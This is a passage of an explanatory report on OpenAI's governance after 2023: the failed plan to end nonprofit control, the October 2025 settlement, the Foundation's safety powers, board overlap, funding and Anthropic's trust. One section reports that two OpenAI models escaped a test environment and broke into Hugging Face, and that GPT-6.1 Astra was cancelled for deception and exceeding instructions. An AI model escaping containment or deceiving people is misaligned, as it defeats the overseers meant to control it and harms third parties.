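- Its own lawyers. Sutskever criticized the legal advice that the board accepted. After the crisis, Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her, according to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.
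- A succession plan. The board appointed Murati without making sure that she would support its decision, and had to look for a replacement within days.
- Protection from its main supplier. A contract could have guaranteed computing through a change of chief executive and limited Microsoft's freedom to recruit OpenAI's staff. Microsoft would presumably have wanted something in return.

Most of these measures cost little compared with a frontier lab's budget. None would have let the nonprofit match a $25 billion offer to its employees, but with good information and a credible successor, fewer employees might have wanted to accept it.

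When Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, OpenAI also added three new directors, an anonymous whistleblower hotline, stricter rules on conflicts of interest and a committee on the mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked similar safety experience. These changes did not reduce OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers or its employees' interest in selling their shares. The law professor Ellen Aprill says outsiders still find it "really hard to know" how well such companies are governed, because they don't have to publish much (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

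## OpenAI's attempt to end nonprofit control and the settlement of October 2025

In October 2024, less than a year after Altman's return, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could turn their investment into debt if it did not convert to a for-profit company within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Together, these terms put $26.6 billion at risk, more than OpenAI lost in the middle two quarters of 2026.

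In a court filing quoted by its critics in Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), OpenAI said investors could withdraw from some funding commitments, or take their money back with interest, if it failed to "simplify its capital structure". A company's capital structure is the set of claims on its money. OpenAI could simplify it by replacing capped profit shares with ordinary ones, without ending the nonprofit's power to choose who ran the business.

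### The plan of December 2024

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed changing both who had claims on its money and who controlled its business. The plan would have transferred the business to a new public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have kept its charitable work and some ordinary shares, with no more say over AI development than any other minority shareholder.

OpenAI promised the nonprofit shares "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors" and said they would multiply what donors had given "manyfold". In January 2025 the press put the stake at about $30 billion, more than 200 times the $137 million donors had given in cash. But the shares would replace the nonprofit's existing claim on OpenAI's profits. The plan included no price for the control the nonprofit would lose.

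OpenAI's main reason was competition. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers listed the money available to rivals: more than $12 billion raised by Musk's company xAI, up to $65 billion that Meta planned to invest that year, and $75 billion at Google. They warned that AGI would end up with companies that had no charitable mission if OpenAI could not keep up.

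The lawyers were writing as advocates, and at least one of their figures looks wrong. They put the cost of developing GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, in the billions of dollars, but by then OpenAI had raised only about $1.2 billion in cash gifts and investment, including Microsoft's $1 billion pledge. The figures for rivals' spending are easier to check, and they show that OpenAI needed far more capital than donors had given it.

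### The case against the plan

The plan's opponents appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

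More than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, signed the open letter in April 2025, according to Fortune. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They argued that because OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, a plan that helps OpenAI build AGI faster serves the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI builds it before its competitors. They said the best reason to prefer OpenAI was its nonprofit's legal duty to the public, which the plan would remove.

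OpenAI could reply that controlling a lab is worth little if the lab has fallen behind. In its charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. The signatories pointed to another part of the charter, in which OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI, and to help it instead. They added that OpenAI could offer its staff, computers and technology to another American lab or to the government. Few investors would put money into a company that might do this, but OpenAI made the commitment before it took their money.

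The signatories also objected that the power to enforce the mission would pass from the attorneys general to large shareholders, who would mostly gain from a balance that favored profit. They thought no sale price could make up for the loss of control. They asked readers to imagine a nonprofit for the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work. The comparison is persuasive if the nonprofit's control shapes what the lab does. That was open to doubt after November 2023, when the directors fired the chief executive but could not keep him out. A critic of the letter could say that OpenAI's nonprofit would be selling a power it could no longer use, and that $30 billion for safety research might achieve more, although OpenAI was not proposing to spend the money on AI safety.

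The letter's most practical objection was that OpenAI had not explained why simpler shares required ending nonprofit control. OpenAI had complained that its board could not directly consider investors' interests. The signatories answered that the board already could, whenever doing so helped the mission.

In a brief they offered to the court in Musk's lawsuit, former OpenAI employees called nonprofit control critical to attracting and retaining staff. OpenAI's lawyers quoted this in defense of the 2019 structure, but they also complained that the structure made it hard to compete for staff because it did not offer employees ordinary shares. Both claims can be true if employees liked working for a company with a charitable mission but disliked being paid in capped profit units. In that case, OpenAI could have helped its recruitment by changing the units while keeping nonprofit control.

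A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Bonta for more in a petition on 9 April 2025. They argued that OpenAI had failed to protect assets it held for charity and had broken the conditions of its tax exemption. They wanted him to block the restructuring, have the nonprofit's assets properly valued, and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that its charitable assets were mainly the nonprofit's stakes in the company, and that nobody had diverted them. The nonprofit had received its capped stake in 2019 in exchange for assets it transferred, at a value set by an independent appraisal. The lawyers also cited Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which controls a for-profit subsidiary. Mozilla is only a partial precedent, because its subsidiary has no outside shareholders.

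### Musk's bid and the price of control

In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. If its economic stake was worth the reported $30 billion, the other $67 billion, more than two-thirds of the price, was mostly for control.

This is a rough estimate, partly because the $30 billion was uncertain. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares it with two valuations of OpenAI from around that time, $157 billion and $340 billion, which put the stake at 9% to 19% of the company. If the right to profits above investors' caps was worth much more than $30 billion, less of Musk's offer was for control.

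Musk's motives are a bigger problem. He owned a competing lab and was suing OpenAI, and his lawyers said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. He could therefore gain from the offer even if the board refused it, and if he expected a refusal, the bid is poor evidence of what he would pay. OpenAI's lawyers called it a sham.

The bid still created a difficulty for OpenAI, because a charity that sells an asset should get a fair price, and regulators now had a public number to compare with OpenAI's own. The nonprofits' petition cited the bid when asking for a new valuation. OpenAI's lawyers later argued that the bid was irrelevant because the nonprofit was no longer giving up control. Keeping the nonprofit in control also meant that OpenAI did not have to put a price on that control.

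Nonprofit control could also protect OpenAI's managers from a takeover. Not for Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to defend against a bid like Musk's. Founders of ordinary companies often use such rights to stay in charge. Whether these rights serve the mission or the managers depends on the nonprofit's directors.

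### The reversal of 5 May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and own a large share of it. OpenAI attributed the decision to consultation with civic leaders and discussions with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says more directly that the change followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The attorneys general could have sued OpenAI, and a lawsuit could have made it miss the deadlines its investors had set.

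OpenAI kept its plan to remove the caps on investors' returns. It said that a capped-profit structure had made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is a weak reason to remove the caps. If competition makes enormous profits unlikely, the caps will rarely reduce what investors receive. Investors would have a strong interest in removing them only if they think such profits are still possible.

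The open letter's organizers welcomed the reversal but thought that the nonprofit needed more than the right to choose directors. The new company's directors would by default have to weigh profit alongside the mission, which the nonprofit did not have to do under the old operating agreement. Not For Private Gain explained that if the nonprofit dismissed directors for favoring profit, their successors would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. The organizers therefore asked for a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that put the mission first, along with stronger powers for the nonprofit or some other way to enforce the clause.

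### The terms of 28 October 2025

Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, when OpenAI completed the recapitalization. The table, based mainly on Not for Private Gain's analysis, compares the result with the old structure and the abandoned plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
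|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the business | Nonprofit, through a subsidiary | Company's own board | Company's own board |
| Who appoints that board | Not applicable | Shareholders | Nonprofit |
| When the mission comes before profit | Always | Never by default | In safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI | Nonprofit | Company | Company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| Who gets profits above the old caps | Nonprofit | Not stated | All shareholders |

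The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors through a special class of stock called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it keeps this power for as long as it holds the stock, and only its own board can decide to give the stock up. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
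- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some issues of Class B common stock
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out Class N for harm

These rights do not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns.

However, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about nine in ten of the other shares, which make up 74% of the total, must vote in favor. Microsoft, with roughly 27%, could therefore block the removal by siding with the Foundation. If the Foundation's stake fell to 20%, about five in six of the other shares would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, so investors could more easily use this power to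 pressure a director than to take over the board.

The strongest protection of the mission covers safety and security issues, on which the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit and can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

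Neither attorney general published a definition of "safety and security". The California memorandum refers to powers that the nonprofit's board gave the committee in September 2024, in a document that OpenAI has not released. Some decisions clearly fall within the committee's remit, such as whether to release a model that could help someone make a weapon. Others are harder to classify. Not for Private Gain objects that the mission does not explicitly come first when OpenAI lobbies, since it might oppose a safety law that would cost it money. Decisions about prices or free access also affect who benefits from AGI, and the directors may weigh the mission against profit when making them.

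The Foundation's power over the company's directors is also weaker than it looks, because mostly the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI explained that every Foundation director except Kolter would also serve on the company's board, "to avoid fragmented governance". Within a year, a second director had to move to serving only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation's directors are therefore mostly supervising themselves. The California memorandum requires annual training on their separate duties, but the company's compliance officer provides it, with outside lawyers.

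The attorneys general can check whether OpenAI is keeping to these terms. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. This gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. Neither side can end the California agreement without the other's consent. OpenAI could have revised its old operating agreement without an attorney general's approval, so in this respect the new protections are harder to remove.

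### What the nonprofit gave up in money

The Foundation received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, and gave up its reported share of about 2% and its right to all profits above investors' and employees' caps. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had urged the two attorneys general in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* to reject an earlier offer of a $100 billion stake. Whether even $130 billion is a good price depends mostly on how successful OpenAI becomes.

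Let V be the total that OpenAI eventually pays out to everyone with a claim on it, and C the most that investors and employees could receive under their caps. If V is larger than C, the nonprofit's receipts under the two rules are:

- old rule: V − C
- new rule: 0.26 × V

The old rule pays more when V − C is greater than 0.26V, which is true when V is greater than about 1.35C.

OpenAI has not published the caps that applied in 2025. Under the 2023 terms that came out at the Musk trial, C was about $269 billion. Four annual increases of 20% would have raised it to about $558 billion. The table uses both figures and ignores the nonprofit's small capped stake.

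| Total paid out (V), billions of dollars | Old rule, C = 269 | Old rule, C = 558 | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| 300 | 31 | 0 | 78 |
| 500 | 231 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 731 | 442 | 260 |
| 5,000 | 4,731 | 4,442 | 1,300 |

The old rule is better for the nonprofit once OpenAI pays out more than $364 billion with the lower caps, or $754 billion with the higher caps.

C would also have grown as OpenAI raised more money. If the investors in the $6.6 billion and $40 billion rounds had accepted caps of seven times their investment, as Microsoft did, they would have added $326 billion. Together with four increases in the older caps, this would have brought C to $884 billion. OpenAI would then have had to pay out about $1.2 trillion before the old rule was better for the nonprofit. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in 2026. So the exchange was not obviously bad for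 the nonprofit, which under the old rule would have been paid only after the investors, whose claims were growing.

But a comparison at a single value of V understates what the nonprofit gave up, because nobody knows V in advance. Suppose OpenAI has a 90% chance of paying out $200 billion and a 10% chance of paying out $3.2 trillion, an average of $500 billion. The 26% stake brings the nonprofit $130 billion on average. With caps of $558 billion, the old rule pays it nothing in the first case and $2.64 trillion in the second, an average of $264 billion. The old claim paid only if OpenAI was extremely successful, which is the outcome OpenAI said it was founded to prepare for.

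The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later on set terms. It gets these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the higher the price is then, the more it gets. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but has not disclosed the amount. If the number of shares didn't change, a tenfold rise from $500 billion would make the company worth $5 trillion, and the warrant would only just be starting to yield shares. If OpenAI paid out that much, the Foundation would receive at least $3.1 trillion more under the old rule, as the last row of the table shows.

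*Not for Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed, since a cautious company might miss the 15-year deadline. The deadline is new, but the nonprofit already had a large financial interest in OpenAI's success through its old right to above-cap profits, which gave it more to gain from extreme profits than the warrant does.

Three other differences affect the comparison. Selling new shares will reduce the Foundation's 26% stake, although it also brings money into the company. The Foundation benefits from no longer having to wait until everyone else has received their maximum. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. The formula also leaves out the value of control, some of which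 the nonprofit lost. It no longer manages the business, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now extend to AGI.

Both attorneys general considered whether the exchange was fair. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze it. Bonta's agreement relies on OpenAI's statement that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Without the caps, the terms of the warrant or the advisers' valuation, outsiders cannot check either attorney general's conclusion. Based on the public figures, the nonprofit did well if OpenAI becomes another very large technology company, but badly if OpenAI earns as much as its founders once hoped.

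### Would investors have refused nonprofit control?

SoftBank went ahead with its investment after OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and paid the last of its commitment in December 2025. Microsoft exchanged its capped claim on profits for roughly 27% of a company whose directors it cannot appoint. These decisions contradict the view that investors at this scale will not accept a nonprofit that chooses the board.

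OpenAI's account of its fundraising doesn't support that claim either. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reads the lawyers' letter of May 2025 as an admission that nonprofit oversight had deterred investors. But the lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined because OpenAI could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", which is an objection to the kind of share on sale. They named none of these investors and gave no figures, so this narrower claim rests on OpenAI's word.

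The settlement is only limited evidence that investors will accept nonprofit control, because the control they accepted in 2025 was weaker than the kind in place since 2019. On matters other than safety and security, the new company's directors may consider stockholders' interests, and nearly all of them also sit on the Foundation's board. Investors might have resisted a nonprofit with its own separate directors and a duty to put the mission first in every decision. Microsoft invested $13 billion on roughly those terms, with a cap on its returns, but by late 2024 new investors were insisting on a way out.

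## Nonprofit control of OpenAI since the recapitalization

Investors paid or promised OpenAI roughly $160 billion in a little over a year after its October 2025 recapitalization. Throughout that time, the OpenAI Foundation kept its right to appoint every director of the company.

### The money investors put in

SoftBank paid most of its 2025 investment after OpenAI had settled with the attorneys general. It paid $7.5 billion in April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end nonprofit control. It paid the other $22.5 billion at a second closing in December, according to BestMediaInfo's *SoftBank completes $41 billion OpenAI investment, secures 11% stake*. Other backers added $11 billion.

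A much larger round followed in February 2026, when Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, valuing OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). By the end of March, investors had committed $122 billion, valuing OpenAI at $852 billion with that money included. SoftBank paid the last $10 billion of its $30 billion on 1 October. Arab48's *تمويل جديد لـ"أوبن إيه آي" بقيمة 11 مليار دولار* (2026) reports that SoftBank had by then invested a total of $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company.

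Nonprofit control did not stop OpenAI from raising capital on this scale. This is weaker evidence that investors who want only a financial return would accept nonprofit control, because Amazon and Nvidia sell computing or chips to AI labs and can profit from those sales no matter who appoints the directors.

The March round also reduced the Foundation's stake. OpenAI sold investors about 14% of the company ($122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion), so if it issued no other new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%. This estimate is probably close, because the same calculation gives SoftBank about 13% after its new purchase, which matches the reported figure. The smaller stake makes it slightly easier for other shareholders to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, but they would still need about six in seven of the shares the Foundation doesn't own.

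### Why the autumn round fell short

OpenAI had more trouble raising money in the autumn. It initially sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg (*OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, NDTV). Reuters reported the initial valuation as $1.5 trillion (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, Channel NewsAsia). By 6 November, OpenAI had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. About a week later, the round stood at $15 billion.

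Bloomberg's report attributes the smaller target to a fall in AI companies' share prices, doubts about how much they were spending on infrastructure, and possible new obstacles to building data centers after the US midterm elections. It does not mention governance. Prospective investors in Anthropic were also lowering their valuations of the company, from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion.

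Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because it also has a body without a profit motive that can elect most of its directors, and investors might have become warier of both labs for that reason. The wider fall in AI stocks is better evidence that governance was not the main problem, since most listed technology companies have ordinary boards. In addition, OpenAI had the same legal structure in March, when it raised a record sum.

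OpenAI's spending is a more likely cause. In February it expected to use up $25 billion of cash during 2026. By December the forecast was $45 billion, with another $40 billion in 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) and IT之家's *比最初预测高 80%！OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026). Both relay reporting by the technology news site The Information. IT之家 adds that the faster spending had put more pressure on the funding round.

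Investors might still pay somewhat less for OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it. Measuring that discount would require comparing OpenAI with a similar lab that has ordinary governance, and there isn't an obvious one. Any discount still left OpenAI with a very high valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

The shortfall also gave investors little leverage over the board. OpenAI held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, more than it expected to use in 2026 and 2027 combined, so it could refuse terms that it might have had to accept if it had been close to running out. In late 2024, by contrast, investors could take back or cut funding if OpenAI did not restructure.

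### The planned stock market listing

*OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reported on 8 June 2026 that OpenAI had taken the first formal step toward an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic had filed a week earlier. A confidential filing lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review a draft that the public cannot see. OpenAI must publish a version before it sells any shares, but until then outsiders cannot check how it explains the Foundation's powers to investors.

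EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, asked the SEC in a letter to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks that its governance creates for shareholders. The coalition was also worried by SEC proposals that would require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations. In July, two of its members, Bracy and Orson Aguilar, described the letter in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026).

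The coalition's main concern was that the Foundation must put its mission ahead of the share price. The Foundation's right to choose the directors does not depend on its 26% stake, so it could sell all of it and still control the board. Shareholders would then own a company controlled by a body that loses nothing when the share price falls. The coalition also pointed out that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define the "safety and security decisions" over which the Foundation has authority. It reported that California's attorney general, answering a public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

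EyesOnOpenAI had earlier pressed California to intervene in the restructuring, so protecting shareholders is probably not its main aim. Full disclosure might also help the Foundation. If investors buy shares after reading that the Foundation may halt a profitable product for safety reasons, they will find it harder to complain or sue if it does.

OpenAI has since delayed the listing. Citing CNBC, Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* describes the autumn round as an intermediate step before an IPO expected in 2027. Nairametrics says the delay gives OpenAI more time to raise private capital. Neither report links the delay to the coalition's letter or to the Foundation.

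### Who sits on the two boards

By September 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom made up the company's entire voting board. Altman sat on both boards and was the only executive on either. The other two Foundation directors were Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. They could attend the company's board meetings as observers but could not vote.

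If the Foundation considered replacing the company's directors for favoring profit, nine of the eleven people voting would be judging their own conduct, and the other two, Kolter and Christiano, could not outvote them. Ellen Aprill, the law professor, told Stokel-Walker that when so many people sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement gave better protection than the earlier plan to end nonprofit control.

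There is a reasonable case for some overlap between the two boards. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lacked their own sources of information, whereas the company's directors receive its plans and accounts directly. But Kolter receives the same information without a vote on the company's board, and more of the Foundation's directors could presumably have that arrangement.

OpenAI's first new director appointments increased the overlap between the two boards. In July 2026, OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial company BNY, would join both boards. Quartz (2026) linked the appointments to the planned listing. Both men know a great deal about running large financial companies, and Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, but neither has a background in AI safety.

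Christiano's appointment in September partly corrected this. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government body that evaluates frontier models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee. His appointment also met OpenAI's commitment to have a second Foundation director who was not on the company's board within a year of the recapitalization. Because OpenAI added a new director to the Foundation's board, no existing director had to give up a vote at the company.

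In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano wrote that AI developers in general, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimate of that risk was 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also said he owned no OpenAI shares.

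Some of those readers doubted that Christiano could remain independent. One argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field, and that working with OpenAI would discourage him from speaking honestly about it. Another pointed out that he had never publicly said whether he signed a promise not to criticize OpenAI when he left in 2021. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement, and a third reader, who had shared the concern, found his explanation reasonable. Other readers asked what the committee does and whether the company could ignore it.

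### Who made the safety decisions of 2026

Under OpenAI's rules, management decides whether to release a model. Stokel-Walker reports that an internal staff group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or his designee decides whether it is safe enough. The Foundation's committee does not have to make that decision, but it can check it by halting a release.

OpenAI had several reasons to use such a check in 2026. In July, two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI suspended some training in August, and in September it paused training of some of its most advanced models. Late that month it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026) explains in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was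 more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

Public accounts suggest that management made the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI said the choice was its own. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision, saying OpenAI had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it gives to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

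Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", but his complaint is that a private company should not decide whether a dangerous product reaches the public. We can't infer from this how the company and the Foundation divided the work. The committee might have asked for the cancellation, approved it, or only been told about it. The same uncertainty applies to the pauses in training.

The cancelled release was also a weak test of the committee's power, because management had already called it off and there was nothing left to veto. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was a harder case. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The committee had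 the power to stop the release but did not. It may have examined the safeguards and found them good enough, or deferred to management. Outsiders can't know which without seeing its reasoning.

It is also unclear whether the committee's power covers training and internal use. The agreement with California allows it to require measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model. One reader of Christiano's statement objected that most of the danger comes before any release, from training models and using them inside the company. The Hugging Face breach, for example, happened during testing. The committee might be able to order changes to training as a lesser measure, but the clause doesn't specify this.

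At least two of the committee's other members, Adam D'Angelo and the retired general Paul Nakasone, are also voting members of the company's board. They may therefore review a release as committee members after hearing the commercial case for it as company directors.

### What the Foundation has done with its wealth

By January 2026, the Foundation was the largest nonprofit in the United States, with a stake worth about $130 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The stake has probably gained value since. If the Foundation holds about 22% of the company, its stake was worth around $275 billion at the autumn price. This value is on paper, since the Foundation could not quickly sell so many shares in an unlisted company.

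The nonprofit had done little charitable work of its own since 2019, when OpenAI moved its research into the new company. Its spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. In its tax return for 2024, the nonprofit listed $7.6 million in grants, and WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that it received $4,433 in contributions that year.

The Foundation has since made much larger promises. The table draws mainly on Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), an article written with help from AI, and on Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

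| Purpose | Amount | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Community work by 208 US nonprofits | $40.5 million | Awarded in December 2025 |
| More grants from the same fund | $9.5 million | Announced in June 2026 |
| A further round from the same fund | $50 million | Planned for later in 2026 |
| Life sciences, especially Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | Forthcoming |
| Resilience to AI, including biosecurity and model safety | Over $130 million | In final preparation |
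| Effects of AI on jobs and the economy | $250 million | Initial commitment |
| Curing disease and AI resilience | $25 billion | No timetable |

The first two rows come to $50 million, or about 0.04% of the $130 billion stake. In March 2026 the Foundation pledged to grant at least $1 billion over the following year, which is less than 1% of the stake. It was looking for an executive director at the time and had not named one by June.

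A slow start is understandable, since the OpenAI Foundation has to hire staff and almost all its wealth is in one unlisted company. However, the law sets no deadline for it to speed up. US tax law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, but the rule doesn't apply to public charities. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the foundation still qualifies as a public charity. If the rule did apply, 5% of its $130 billion would be $6.5 billion a year, more than six times what it pledged in March.

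Two of the people running the grant programs also have close ties to the company. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the program to prepare society for the risks of advanced AI. Anna Makanju, who helps nonprofits adopt AI, used to run OpenAI's global policy work. Both know the technology well, but Zaremba might find it awkward to fund research that embarrasses OpenAI, and the nonprofits Makanju helps could become OpenAI's customers. Jacob Trefethen, who heads the life sciences program, came from outside OpenAI, after directing more than $500 million in grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

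### Does owning stock help the mission?

OpenAI argues that the company's profits and the Foundation's mission support each other. Taylor wrote in 2025 that the new structure ensures the two "advance together". When the company becomes more valuable, the Foundation has more to spend on curing diseases or protecting people from AI. On this view, a nonprofit without a large stake would have had far less to give. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* describes the mission as "a multi-faceted endeavor", so grants for medical research can count toward it along with the safe development of AI.

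Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who specializes in nonprofits, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on whether the wealth goes to charity, but that it is equally important whether OpenAI's products serve humanity. The Foundation could spend its wealth well on charity and still fail to ensure that the products serve humanity. For example, it could approve a dangerous model and spend the resulting gains on Alzheimer's research.

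The Foundation could have a strong financial motive not to block a major release. Suppose it holds 22% of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If its safety committee blocked a release and OpenAI's value fell by 10% as a result, the Foundation would lose about $27.5 billion on paper, more than its entire $25 billion commitment to health and resilience. The directors could not keep any of that money themselves, and the company's rules require them to ignore it on safety matters. But that rule would be harder to follow if they believed the Foundation's grants would save more lives than the delay.

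The Foundation doesn't need its stake to keep control, as EyesOnOpenAI pointed out to the SEC. Once the company is listed, the Foundation could sell shares gradually and invest the money elsewhere. It would then have cash for grants and less to lose from a cautious decision about a model, although its warrant would still give it an interest in a tenfold rise in the share price. Directors who care mainly about independent oversight would therefore have a reason to start selling soon. Those who care mainly about grants would have a reason to wait, because selling too early could mean missing large gains if OpenAI continued to grow.

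## Anthropic's trust, founder share and stock market listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the company's directors but has no claim on its profits, so unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it would lose no money if a delayed release cut the company's value. But the trust has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, and Anthropic's founders can abolish it if enough other shareholders agree.

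### A company first, a trust two years later

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, when it was already a capped-profit company under a nonprofit board. They were concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, WGCU reports. In 2021 they set up Anthropic as a single for-profit company rather than copying OpenAI's structure. It was a public benefit corporation and could sell shares from the start. That year it raised $124 million from investors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who also funds AI safety research. That was almost as much as OpenAI's early donors gave in cash over several years.

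Anthropic says in its registration statement that its corporate form lets its leaders weigh humanity's interests alongside investors', according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (The Straits Times). *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's aim to "help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI.

Anthropic's corporate form lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but shareholders normally choose the directors and can replace those who do. In 2023 Anthropic therefore created the trust, whose trustees would elect some of the directors.

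The founders helped select the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*). They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. One of the trust's five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Anthropic recently announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Another recent appointee is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

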